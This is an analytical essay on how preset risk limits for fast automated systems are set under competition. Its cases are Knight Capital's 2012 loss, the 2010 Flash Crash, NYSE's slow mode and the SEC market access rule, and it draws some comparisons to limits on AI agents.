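# Common limits and firm-chosen limits under competition, in financial markets and in AI

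## Who sets the limits on fast automated systems

Some automated systems act too quickly, or take too many steps, for a person to approve each action. Programs that trade shares are the oldest large example, and AI agents, which carry out tasks by running code, sending messages or making payments, are a newer one. The people responsible for such systems usually control them through ex ante limits, which are bounds that people set in advance and a computer applies automatically. For example, a trading program may hold no more than $2 million of stock, or an agent may pay no bill above $500. A firm with a tight limit may lose business to a rival with a loose one, so whether a limit lasts depends a good deal on who sets it and who else it binds.

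### Why people cannot approve every step

Share trading is the most extreme case of the problem. An order is an instruction to buy or sell a security. Investors usually give orders to a broker, a firm with direct access to venues, the exchanges and other systems where people trade securities. Routing is choosing a venue and sending the order there. Latency is the delay between a firm's decision to trade and the arrival of its order at the venue.

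Trading firms spend heavily to react faster. When news changes what a share is worth, offers that other firms posted at the old price become bargains, and several firms race to take them before those other firms can cancel them. Aquilina and colleagues measured these races in shares of the large British companies in the FTSE 100 index. According to *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), they found that a typical race lasts five to ten microseconds (millionths of a second), that each share has about one race a minute, and that races make up about a fifth of trading volume. A human takes about a fifth of a second to react, at least twenty thousand times as long.

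People can be too slow even for events that last much longer. Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, began updating its order router on 27 July 2012, and a technician missed one of the eight servers, which kept its old code. On 1 August customer orders triggered that code. While handling 212 small orders, the router sent out millions of its own, and in about 45 minutes it made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million. It later settled with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), senior staff noticed at the opening that a large position was building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but nobody had connected it to the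 software that sent the orders. The monitoring tool gave no alerts, lagged when volume was high, and did not display the limits, so staff had to know them already.

If Knight had connected the account's limit to its trading system, the computer would have checked each new order against the limit and blocked any that exceeded it, without anyone first having to work out what was wrong. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, counting both shares bought and shares sold short, which is more than three thousand times the account's limit. A preset limit keeps people in charge without making the system wait for them. They do the slow work of deciding how much the firm can afford to risk beforehand, and they can later change the limit and review the orders the computer blocked.

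The problem with AI agents is more the number of steps they take than the speed of each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on usage records of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default waits for a person to approve each action. New users turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they seem to have replaced approving each action with watching and stepping in. These figures cover one company's product, used overwhelmingly for software work, up to early 2026. Watching and stepping in may be enough for a programming session, but it was not enough to save Knight.

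Guidance for organisations that use agents has moved the same way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats human approval of every action as impossible once agents carry out long chains of actions, and calls for human decisions at defined points instead. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends that organisations restrict an agent's tools and access at the planning stage. One of its examples is an agent that works alone but needs a person's approval for any payment above a set amount.

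A preset limit covers only what somebody anticipated. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about kill switches, which shut a system down when certain events occur, because someone has to anticipate and specify those events. Knight had the same problem. Its router limited an order's price to within 9.5% of the market, but the limit did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as all 212 had. So there is a case for keeping some human power to intervene. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, argues that people should keep the authority to halt as a last resort, along with authority over the specification that machines check against. In a five-microsecond race, a halt that waits for a person to notice is of very little use, so the halt itself has to be a preset limit.

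Limits also have drawbacks. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that oversight can be expensive for the firms that deploy agents and can undermine the autonomy that made the agents attractive. In trading, a check that added five microseconds to every order would take up an entire short race. Firms care about such margins. According to *Communication Strategies for Low-Latency Trading* (2015), high-frequency traders would much rather have a channel faster than everyone else's, even if it sometimes fails.

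### Three ways to set a limit

Knight's $2 million limit was firm-chosen. Knight set it, could change it alone, and neglected to enforce it.

Knight was also subject to a control mandate, a rule that requires every firm to have a limit but lets each firm choose how tight it is. The SEC adopted this mandate, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to venues to maintain controls reasonably designed to keep out erroneous orders and orders above preset credit and capital thresholds, and it requires the chief executive to certify the controls. Because brokers pick their own thresholds, a cautious broker and a bold one can in principle set very different ones and both comply.

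Under a common limit, the rule itself sets the number. If the law capped the value of orders a broker may send in a minute, every broker would face the same ceiling and none could raise it alone. A joint rule that competitors must follow would have the same effect. A regulator could scale a common limit to a firm's size, but an equal limit is the simplest kind and most clearly removes the advantage of setting a looser one. A common limit has a weakness that firm-chosen limits lack, because one badly chosen number is wrong for the whole market. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) makes the related point that AI regulators who cannot assess how risky a system is may be too strict or too lenient.

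### Two firms, strict or loose

Suppose two firms, A and B, sell the same service, and each runs its system under either a strict or a loose limit. The table gives their profits, with A's first. The numbers are invented, and only how they compare matters.

| | B strict | B loose |
|---|---|---|
| **A strict** | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
| **A loose** | 10, 3 | 5, 5 |

If firm B keeps strict limits, firm A earns 8 by doing the same and 10 by loosening. If B loosens, A earns 3 by staying strict and 5 by loosening. A therefore earns 2 more by loosening either way, and so does B. Both loosen and earn 5, though each would earn 8 if both stayed strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Neither firm has to be reckless for this to happen, because a firm that loosens after its rival is only raising its earnings from 3 to 5.

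More trust between the firms would not help. If A thinks B will stay strict with probability p, A earns on average 8p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 5p by being strict and 10p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 5p by being loose. Being loose earns A 2 more for every value of p, even when A is certain that B will stay strict.

A large enough penalty for loosening keeps both firms strict. Let F be the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance that a regulator catches the firm. Loosening now earns 10 − F against a strict rival and 5 − F against a loose one, while staying strict still earns 8 and 3. Once F is above 2, staying strict earns more in both cases, so both firms stay strict, earn 8 each, and pay no fines. If the regulator catches only one loosening in ten, the fine has to exceed 20, which is four times the 5 that each firm earns when both are loose and there is no penalty.

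The three arrangements differ in what conduct incurs the penalty F. A firm that loosens a limit it chose itself faces no penalty beyond any embarrassment. A control mandate penalises a firm that has no limit, or an unreasonable one, but barely changes the choice between a strict limit and a merely adequate one. A common limit penalises loosening itself.

There is a single threshold because loosening gains a firm 2 whether its rival is strict or loose. If a lone strict firm earned 1 instead of 3, loosening would still gain 2 against a strict rival but would gain 4 against a loose one. A penalty of 3 would then leave two stable outcomes. If both firms are strict, neither wants to loosen, because it would earn 7 instead of 8. If both are loose, neither wants to tighten, because it would earn 1 instead of 2. Trust matters in this version, because A does better to be strict only if it thinks B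 is more likely than not to be strict.

Real firms also compete more than once. If B would respond to any loosening by A with permanently loose limits of its own, A would gain 2 now and lose 3 in every later round. A would lose overall if it values next round's profit at more than 40% of this round's. Askell and colleagues accept that single-round games make cooperation look harder than it is, but they also suggest that very rapid AI progress would make the contest more like a single round. The threat of retaliation also depends on B noticing that A has loosened its limits, and a setting inside a rival's software is not easy to observe.

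The clearest evidence of this kind of trap in trading is about speed, not limits as such. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the race for low latency as a prisoner's dilemma in which every firm must pay for speed to keep others from exploiting its out-of-date prices, and investors bear the cost through a wider gap between buying and selling prices. By the London estimates in *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, a market design that removed these races would cut that cost of trading by about a sixth.

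### Schelling's hockey helmets

*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), by the economist Thomas Schelling, is the classic statement of the problem. It starts from a *Newsweek* report on ice hockey, written after a stick badly injured the head of Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins. Many players believed that helmets would put them at a disadvantage, and others feared ridicule. One called it foolish to go without a helmet but said he did so because the others did. If the league forced them to wear helmets, he said, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind". Another, Don Awrey, announced that he would start wearing one whatever anybody thought, but Schelling noted that he did not.

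A player can consistently want a helmet rule and skate without a helmet when there is no rule, because the rule would also apply to everyone else. A column in the Taipei Times (2005), published when Schelling won the Nobel prize, adds that players who choose to skate without helmets almost always favour a helmet rule in secret ballots. All of this evidence is anecdotal, and it illustrates the argument more than it tests it.

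For larger groups, Schelling asks how many members must hold back before they benefit from doing so, and calls the smallest such number k. If k is the whole group, a limit is worth joining only if it covers everyone. If k is smaller, a partial group can gain from its own restraint, though outsiders gain more. Whaling is the hard case, because if enough vessels hunt without limit, no number of restrained vessels will benefit from their restraint. A lighthouse is easier, since a few shipowners can split the cost and still benefit while others use the light for free. Whether a common limit has to cover every competitor therefore depends on how much damage those outside it can do.

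A rule can also change the payoffs just by existing. A player who chooses to wear a helmet may look timid, but a baseball batter whose league requires one does not. A firm that slows its systems down might likewise look timid unless a rule requires it, though Schelling does not discuss firms in this context.

Solving the firms' shared problem may be bad for everyone else. The 8 in the table is the firms' profit. Schelling warns that the people who organise such restraint can be racketeers or would-be monopolists. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war, which traps the companies but benefits their customers. So the public case for a common limit on automated systems has to rest on the harm that loose limits do to people outside the group.

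### When a strict firm does well anyway

The game no longer applies if customers pay a strict firm a premium of more than 2, whatever its rival does. Strict is then the best choice even without a regulator, for the same reason as with the fine. But customers have to be able to tell which firm is careful. Askell and colleagues doubt that buyers of AI systems can, since even the people who build complex models have trouble predicting how they will fail.

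A firm that bears its own losses may also choose a strict limit without being required to. If a loose limit brings a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 300, the average loss of 3 outweighs the gain of 2. (The payoffs in the table would already include such losses if the firm foresaw them.) But Knight stood to bear the loss itself and still had no automatic limit on its total exposure. Firms can underrate a rare disaster, and, as Askell and colleagues point out, a company cannot pay out more than it has, so it may give too little weight to the worst outcomes. Knight's trades also left some other traders with worse prices than they otherwise would have got. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by more than 10%.

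The pressure is also weaker for a firm with no close rival, because its customers have nowhere else to go if it sets a strict limit. Askell and colleagues cite work on long-running development races in which the leader has less reason to give up safety for speed as its lead grows, and formal models of AI races have similar results. They add that being first may matter less than people assume, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research. Trading firms have much less room to set strict limits. In the London data, six firms accounted for most of the wins and losses, and the margin between them was a few microseconds.

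## The New York Stock Exchange's own slow mode on 6 May 2010

Exchanges compete for orders, and in 2010 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had a limit that its rivals did not. When a share's price moved too far too fast, NYSE switched it from automatic trading to a slower auction, while other venues carried on at full speed. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and then recovered almost as fast. During the half-hour around the crash, NYSE's slow mode took effect in about a thousand securities. It seems to have kept absurd prices off NYSE, but it may have pushed orders towards venues where those prices were still possible.

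### How the slow mode worked

NYSE called the triggers Liquidity Replenishment Points. Liquidity is the supply of orders available to trade against near the current price, and the pause was meant to let more of them arrive. The fullest account of the slow mode that day is in *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets. In slow mode NYSE still displayed a price for the stock, but nobody could trade at it immediately. Other venues and brokers' routing software could therefore ignore that price, but did not have to.

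The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (January 2010) described a market in which many automated venues competed for orders in the same stocks. A broker with shares to sell in a falling market could wait for NYSE's auction and risk a further drop in price, or sell at once on another venue.

An invented example shows how that choice could move a price. Suppose buyers on NYSE are offering $30 for up to 5,000 shares, while buyers on other venues are offering $29.50 for 300 shares, $28 for another 200, and one cent for any beyond that. Someone who sells 1,000 shares would normally get $30 for each, or $30,000. If NYSE is in slow mode and the broker sells elsewhere, the seller gets $8,850 for the first 300 shares, $5,600 for the next 200 and $5 for the last 500, a total of $14,455, and the stock has traded at a penny. The NYSE buyers are still there, and an auction a little later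 might have sold all the shares near $30, but the broker could not reach them at that moment.

### The afternoon of 6 May

Worries about Greek debt had weighed on markets since the morning. SEC chairman Mary Schapiro testified that by 2:00 p.m. New York time the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was down 161 points, or about 1.5%. Stocks on NYSE had been entering slow mode more often than usual since about 1:00 p.m. The staffs found slow-mode pauses of more than a second in over 200 securities between 2:00 and 2:30, and in about 1,000 between 2:30 and 3:00. That was about three in ten of the 3,277 securities traded that afternoon for which NYSE was the main exchange.

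At about 2:32 a trader began selling E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies, to hedge against losses elsewhere. The sales, which ended at about 2:51, made up about 9% of the volume in the contract during that time. At 2:37 and 2:38 Nasdaq and a smaller exchange in the same group stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange owned by NYSE's parent company. The rules allow an exchange to do this when another repeatedly takes more than a second to respond. At about 2:40 prices began to fall rapidly on many venues.

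The most extreme prices came after 2:45. Market makers, firms that quote prices to both buy and sell a stock, had to keep both quotes in place at all times. Some did so with stub quotes, such as a bid of one cent, which they never expected anyone to accept. Once sellers had used up the real bids in a stock, a market order, which takes whatever price is available, traded against the stub. Bids for Accenture, a consulting company listed on NYSE, fell from about $30 at 2:47:47 to one cent at 2:47:54. Within the same second, some of its shares traded at a penny and others at more than $30. The price recovered within seconds.

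The exchanges and the industry's self-regulator later cancelled 20,761 trades, nearly all at prices at least 60% away from the security's 2:40 price. More than half had taken place between 2:45 and 2:50, and 7,416 were at five cents or less. The shares involved would have been worth $212.4 million at 2:40 prices. Nasdaq accounted for 59.3% of the cancelled trades and NYSE Arca for 23.6%. NYSE cancelled none, and the staffs thought the slow mode was the likely reason.

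Many other bad trades stood because the exchanges used a 60% threshold for canceling trades this time. When an error affects only one or a few securities, they typically cancel trades that are 10% to 20% off. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made about 8,000 trades in exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of securities and trade like a share, at prices 20% to 60% below those of 2:40.

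### Whether the slow mode made the crash worse

The staffs described two opposing views of the slow mode without naming who held them. Critics thought that it caused a net loss of liquidity, because brokers sent orders to other venues for immediate execution, and that this loss could have pushed some NYSE stocks down further than the rest of the market. Defenders thought the pauses brought in extra buyers, who absorbed some of the selling.

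Terrence Duffy, executive chairman of CME Group, which owns the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, sided with the critics. Five days after the crash, he told a House subcommittee that inconsistent rules had worsened the fall in certain stocks, because orders went to less liquid electronic venues when NYSE slowed down (*Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*, 2010). He had an interest in the answer, since the staffs were also investigating whether futures trading on his exchange had led the fall. NYSE maintained that steadier prices protected investors, and was still arguing this to the SEC when the slow mode was about to end, according to *NYSE Retiring LRP Ahead of Limit Measures*, a trade-press article from WatersTechnology.

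The CFTC and SEC staffs' own figures do not support the claim in Euromoney's *CFTC and SEC review the flash crash* that it was close to obvious the slow mode had made things worse. NYSE traded only the stocks listed on it, so its slow mode never applied to Nasdaq-listed stocks. If brokers avoiding NYSE had been a major cause of the extreme prices, NYSE-listed securities should have had clearly more cancelled trades than Nasdaq-listed ones.

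| Main listing exchange | Securities traded | Securities with cancelled trades | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYSE | 3,277 | 56 | 1.7% |
| Nasdaq | 2,946 | 42 | 1.4% |
| NYSE Arca | 1,088 | 225 | 20.7% |
| Amex | 567 | 3 | 0.5% |

The gap between NYSE and Nasdaq is small. The two exchanges list different kinds of companies, and cancelled trades capture only the most extreme prices, so the slow mode could still have helped or hurt by a modest amount. NYSE Arca, where almost all ETFs have their main listing, did far worse than either. Nearly 83% of the securities with cancelled trades did not trade on NYSE, and the staffs noted that the slow mode could not have affected these directly. It could have affected them indirectly, because most ETFs track an index and the staffs thought the steepest falls in individual securities had probably pulled down some ETFs.

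The data on where people traded also fit the critics' account poorly. NYSE's share of all US trades rose from 11.7% in the twenty minutes before 2:40 to 14.6% in the twenty minutes after. A decline in trading outside exchanges accounts for some of the rise, but NYSE's share of trades on exchanges also rose, from about 15% to about 17%. However, these figures cover the whole market, while the dispute is about the seconds when a particular stock was in slow mode. NYSE could have lost orders in that stock during those seconds while gaining trades overall.

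In their preliminary report, the staffs concluded only that the slow mode's contribution needed further study. According to Euromoney, Schapiro told reporters more broadly that the disruption "was exacerbated by disparate trading rules and conventions across the exchanges".

BATS, a newer electronic exchange, may also have protected its trades with a rule of its own. It handled about a sixth of all trades during the crash but only 5.3% of the cancelled ones. The staffs suggested this could be because BATS did not refresh stub quotes.

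### The five-second pause in Chicago

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) also had its own limit that day, and that limit has a much better reputation. It dealt with stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. In a falling market, each sale can push the price down to the next stop level and set off another sale. If a chain of stop orders would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, or about 0.6%, CME's computers stopped matching trades for five seconds. During the pause, traders could still enter, change and cancel orders, but they could not enter new market orders.

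At 2:45:27 the E-mini was trading just under 1070. Several sellers took it down to 1062, where a stop order for 150 contracts pushed it to 1058.25 and a second of the same size took it to 1056. The pause began at 2:45:28. Trading resumed at 1056.75, and the price climbed to 1097 over the next three minutes.

Duffy credited the pause with helping the recovery. Slides from a joint meeting of the CFTC and SEC (2010) on 24 May also show the rebound starting at the pause. But in Duffy's account, several firms had already started buying again when the price reached 1056, so the market may have been turning before the pause began. The same mechanism had triggered several times over the previous few years, including during the 2008 financial crisis, but the evidence for its effect on 6 May comes from a single pause.

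The pause did not stop individual shares from falling. Accenture dropped to a penny more than two minutes after E-mini trading had resumed, and most of the cancelled trades took place after the futures market had begun to recover.

CME could act alone because no other exchange traded the E-mini, so nobody could sell the contract elsewhere during the five-second pause. A seller could have turned to a close substitute, SPY, an ETF that tracks the same index and trades on many stock venues. But by Duffy's figures, the value of E-mini trading between 2:40 and 3:00 was three to four times that of SPY, and eight to ten times at the peak, so SPY could have absorbed only part of the selling. When NYSE slowed trading in a stock, by contrast, a broker could sell the same share on several other exchanges.

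The two limits differed in other ways. CME's pause was short and automatic, while NYSE's slow mode handed the stock to a manual auction. The E-mini was one of the most heavily traded contracts in the world, whereas many of the stocks that collapsed had few buyers even before the crash. So the contrast does not prove that the lack of a rival venue mattered, although that lack is the most natural explanation for why CME's pause left sellers with nowhere better to go.

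How well a limit works when one exchange adopts it alone also depends on its purpose. NYSE could avoid carrying out trades at absurd prices by itself, and its record of no cancelled trades suggests that it did. To steady a stock's price, it needed other venues to pause as well, because buyers and sellers could still set the price elsewhere. Pausing alone might even be worse for this purpose than not pausing, because sellers can't reach the buyers on the paused venue and must sell on the others. In Schelling's terms, one exchange was a large enough group to pause the E-mini, but steadying a stock's price took most of the exchanges that traded it.

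### The end of the slow mode

There is little sign that NYSE lost business to its looser rivals, as the strict firm does in the two-firm game. Its parent group's share of trading in NYSE-listed stocks rose from 34.1% in April to 37.8% in May, the highest since June 2009 (NYSE Euronext, 2010). Some of that gain may have come from NYSE Arca, which belonged to the group but had no slow mode, and one unusual month is weak evidence about the long run. But NYSE told the SEC that the slow mode had for years been "a key selling point of the exchange to both investors and listed companies". If that was true, some customers favoured a strict venue, which is one of the conditions under which a firm can keep its own limit under competition.

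NYSE already had its own limits, but it wanted its rivals to be required to have them too. WatersTechnology's *Industry Seeks Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* reports that after the crash, NYSE's operators suggested that market-wide circuit breakers could prevent a repeat. The existing market-wide halt had not triggered because the Dow fell just under 10%, and the threshold at that hour was 20%. Duffy also asked that circuit breakers for individual stocks, including NYSE's, work the same way on every venue.

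The common rule that followed was limit up-limit down, a system of price bands that applies to each stock wherever it trades. NYSE argued for keeping its slow mode, but the SEC went ahead with the common bands. Market commentators told WatersTechnology that the SEC preferred one mechanism on all exchanges to a different one at each. NYSE had kept the slow mode through years of competition with faster venues, and retired it only after regulators had chosen the common bands, before the bands took effect.

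## Unfiltered market access and the SEC's 2010 rule

Brokers compete for fast customers much as exchanges compete for orders, and they can do so by offering fewer checks. By 2009 some US brokers let customers send orders straight to exchanges under the broker's name, with no automatic checks. The SEC ended this in November 2010 with Rule 15c3-5, often called the market access rule, which Knight Capital later broke.

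### Trading under a broker's name

US law requires members of an exchange to be registered brokers. A hedge fund that wants to trade there must use a member's identifier, a code that shows the exchange whose order it is, and the member is legally responsible for all trading under that code.

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, the release that adopted the rule, describes two ways for a broker to let customers use its code. With direct market access, the customer's orders pass through the broker's computers before reaching the exchange. With sponsored access, they bypass those computers. Sponsored access is "naked", or unfiltered, if nobody applies an automatic check before the order reaches the venue. Some brokers relied on the customer's assurance that it had its own controls.

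Customers could trade faster because their orders did not pass through the broker's systems. They could also keep their strategies more private and pay less in commissions and exchange fees. Exchanges give discounts to members that trade a lot, so customers who pooled their orders under one broker's code could get a lower rate. As an invented example, suppose an exchange charges 0.30 cents a share, or 0.25 cents to members that trade more than 20 million shares a day. Ten firms that each trade 3 million shares a day would pay the higher rate separately, but would save a combined $15,000 a day by trading under one broker's code. The broker gained volume that it might not otherwise have attracted.

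Nobody seems to have measured naked access well. The SEC reported an estimate of 38% of the average daily volume of the US stock market, which it took from a December 2009 *Wall Street Journal* article citing a report by Aite Group, a research firm. Lime Brokerage, which commented on the SEC's proposal, gave a range of 10% to 38%, and even 10% of US trading is a lot to run without checks. Aite Group also estimated that sponsored access of all kinds made up 50% of volume, while a Nasdaq executive said in early 2009 that it might be a little over 15% on his exchange.

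In the SEC's example, a faulty trading program repeats an order for 300 shares at $20. Trading programs could already send more than 1,000 orders a second, so if nobody noticed for two minutes, the program could send 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Some of those orders might not trade, so the amount actually traded could be much smaller. The broker would be responsible for whatever did trade, and under naked access it might not know that anything was happening.

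Smaller accidents had already happened. Google shares fell by as much as 93% on 30 September 2008 after one market participant flooded an exchange with erroneous orders. In September 2009 Southwest Securities announced a quarterly loss of $6.3 million because it had failed to control another broker that traded through it and far exceeded its credit limit.

Some brokers refused to offer naked access because they thought it too risky. The SEC warned that without a rule, competitive pressure could compel them to offer it anyway. This is the two-firm game from earlier, with a broker that checks orders as the strict firm. The SEC's warning was a forecast, and it did not name a broker that had given in. However, even the low estimate of naked access's market share suggests that customers wanted it enough that a broker would lose business by refusing.

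Nasdaq had tried to deal with the problem on its own exchange with a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of the market access they sold. The SEC approved the rule in January 2010, but Nasdaq postponed it until 360 days after the approval. A rule on one exchange has the same weakness as NYSE's slow mode, because customers who dislike it can trade the same shares elsewhere. The SEC wanted one rule for all venues partly to stop firms from choosing the venue with the laxest rule.

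### What the rule requires

The broker's computers must apply these checks before an order reaches a venue:

| Check | What it blocks |
|---|---|
| Credit threshold | Orders that would take a customer over the total the broker has set for it |
| Capital threshold | Orders that would take the broker's own trading over a preset total |
| Price and size | Orders at implausible prices or in implausible amounts |
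| Duplicates | Orders that appear to repeat earlier ones by mistake |
| Legal conditions | Orders that break trading rules, for example during a halt |
| Restricted securities | Orders in securities that the broker or customer may not trade |

The broker must also allow only people it has approved to use its trading systems, and give its surveillance staff an immediate report of each trade.

The thresholds apply to all orders sent, including those that have not yet traded, because a fast program can build up a large exposure before anyone adds up its trades. Goldman Sachs had asked the SEC to count only completed trades. The SEC refused, but it recognised that some strategies cancel most of their orders. A broker may therefore weight open orders by the chance that they will trade, as long as it uses a reasonable model and keeps checking the model's accuracy. If the model predicts that 5%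 of a customer's orders will trade, a $1 million threshold allows $20 million of open orders. Two brokers with the same threshold but different models can allow their customers quite different amounts of open orders.

The rule puts these checks under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". Only the broker can change the settings, for example to raise a customer's credit limit during the day. It may buy the software from an independent company or use an exchange's optional risk tools, but it must investigate whether they work. It may not rely on software built by the customer, because the SEC considers that to be the customer policing itself. A customer can still add tighter limits of its own.

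The one exception is that a broker with market access can sign a contract handing over particular legal checks, such as watching for insider trading, to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the investors behind the orders better. The broker with market access remains responsible for the results, and it can't hand over the financial thresholds.

At least once a year the broker must review how well its controls work, following written procedures, and keep a record of the review. The chief executive then certifies that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. Some firms asked to let a risk officer or an outside company certify instead, but the SEC insisted on the chief executive because it wanted the most senior management to be responsible.

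Most of the rule took effect on 14 July 2011 and the rest that November. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, says on its *Market Access* page that naked access "has effectively been prohibited". Its 2025 oversight report still covered the topic, so brokers' compliance still concerns the regulator.

### Each broker's own number

Rule 15c3-5 contains no dollar amount or formula. The SEC rejected a "one-size-fits-all" standard and asked for "appropriate" thresholds, which each broker sets after looking into a customer's finances, business and trading patterns. For example, it expected a check for duplicate orders to be looser for a high-frequency trader than for an individual investor. The rule is therefore a control mandate for the size of the limits, but its requirement to have checks is common to every broker.

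The faulty program in the SEC's example shows how much the choice of credit threshold matters. With a threshold of $10 million and no discount for open orders, the broker's computer would block the program after 1,666 orders, in less than two seconds. With a threshold of $100 million, the program would run for about 17 seconds. Either is much better than two minutes, and either broker might be complying with the rule if its customer could afford the exposure.

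Brokers could still compete by raising their thresholds within these bounds. A customer loses a trade when its broker blocks a legitimate order, so it has a reason to prefer a broker with a higher threshold. The broker has a reason to keep its threshold low, because it may have to cover losses that the customer can't pay. Both incentives already existed when naked access was spreading. The rule adds a duty for brokers to justify their thresholds to regulators and prevents customers from choosing a broker that has no thresholds.

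The SEC thought the rule "may promote competition by establishing a level playing field" for brokers. Wedbush Securities, a broker, similarly argued that if every order had to go through certain filters, no firm could gain speed by skipping them, and firms would be more willing to use them. Both arguments support requiring brokers to have checks, but they apply less well to how strict those checks are.

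Several commenters wanted a narrower rule covering only naked access. The SEC applied the rule to all trading by brokers with market access, including trading with their own money, because software failures and mistyped orders can happen under any arrangement. GETCO, a trading firm, agreed that the rule should cover brokers' own trading so that all firms would face common expectations.

The SEC estimated that the rule would cost 1,375 brokers $114.4 million to adopt and $112.9 million a year to run, or a little over $80,000 each per broker. It assumed that 95% of brokers would only need to upgrade their existing systems, and estimated that a broker that had to build one from scratch would spend about $300,000 in the first year. It also expected an average broker to spend $2,640 on setting its thresholds and about eight times as much on five hours of the chief executive's time.

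Brokers thought the SEC's cost estimate was far too low. Pershing put the technology alone at $500,000 to $1 million a year, and Wedbush put it at more than $2 million. The SEC replied that its figures were averages and that most brokers were already close to complying. Both sides could be right, since a large broker's costs may be far above the average. But the SEC based its average on conversations with industry participants, and the brokers were estimating the cost of a rule they would have to pay for.

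Jane Street, a trading firm, argued that sponsored access helped smaller brokers compete with large ones by giving them fast connections and volume discounts they couldn't get on their own. The American Bar Association's securities committee warned that the extra delay from the rule would make some small firms' trading programs useless. The SEC accepted that the rule could drive smaller brokers to merge, reduce competition and raise trading costs, but decided that preventing unfiltered access was worth it. It noted that only 21 of the brokers it had counted met its legal definition of small, which is capital of $500,000 or less. A firm with far more capital than that can still be much smaller than its rivals, so the count doesn't fully answer the objections.

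### How Knight failed to comply

Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012, when the rule had been in force for over a year. The orders went through Knight's own systems, not through naked access, so a rule limited to sponsored access would not have covered them.

Knight's loss shows how much a control mandate depends on a firm's own assessment of its controls. Before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance department reviewed its controls with the business and technology staff and concluded that they were good enough. The review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. The SEC found that Knight had been breaking the rule since July 2011, so the loss does not show that a firm could have complied and still failed in this way.

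Knight checked orders before they reached the router, which split each one into smaller orders, but nothing compared the orders the router sent with the ones it had received. The old code that ran on 1 August had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved that count to another part of the program and did not retest the old code. When customer orders triggered the code seven years later, it kept sending orders because it no longer had the count that would have stopped it.

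Knight also had an earlier warning. After a disaster drill on a weekend in October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed that desk's system and added a step to the drill's checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate, which stated that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule but not that its controls complied. The SEC treated this as a violation but accepted that it was a drafting mistake and that he thought he was certifying compliance. With the correct wording, the certificate would have met the formal requirement but still been wrong about Knight's controls. He had relied on a report signed by eight senior employees, who also believed that Knight was complying, so his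 signature added no independent check.

Before the market opened on the day of the accident, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Nobody had designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. After trading began, the technology team tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which set off the old code on those servers as well.

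An automatic limit would have been much faster, but the savings would have depended on the limit Knight chose. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a connected $2 million limit would have stopped the router within about a second. A firm-wide limit of $500 million would have taken more than three minutes to stop it, and Knight would have lost about $35 million if it had lost the same proportion on those positions as it actually did. These figures are rough because the positions did not grow at a steady pace. The rule does not specify what limit a firm of Knight's size should have.

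Knight agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant to review its controls, in the first enforcement action under the market access rule (SEC, 2013). In the earlier game, a regulator can keep firms strict with a large enough expected penalty. Here the penalty was less than 3% of what Knight lost in the accident. If the risk of losing hundreds of millions hadn't led Knight to connect its limit, a possible $12 million fine was unlikely to. An inspection before the accident might have helped more, because the rule requires brokers to keep a written description of their controls for examiners, and Knight's was still incomplete when its chief executive signed the certificate.

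### The race to make checks faster

Once every broker had to check orders, brokers and technology companies began to compete on the speed of those checks. A-Team Insight's trade blog post *Not Much Ado About …*, published the day the rule took effect, reports that the bank Nomura and a unit of the broker ConvergEx had just announced improvements to their trading systems, with an emphasis on fast checks. Some firms used field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips that engineers can configure for a single task. Fixnetix, a technology company, had a product that could run more than 20 checks in under 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second).

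That is about a fiftieth of the shortest typical race in the later London data. If the figure is right, a fast customer would lose very little by having its orders checked, and the main argument for naked access mostly disappears for anyone who can afford the equipment. But the figure is from 2011, covers one product, and may not include the time an order takes to reach the chip. Smaller brokers could rent checks from an outside company. The SEC had estimated the price at about $4,000 a month for each venue, though the cheapest service was probably not the fastest.

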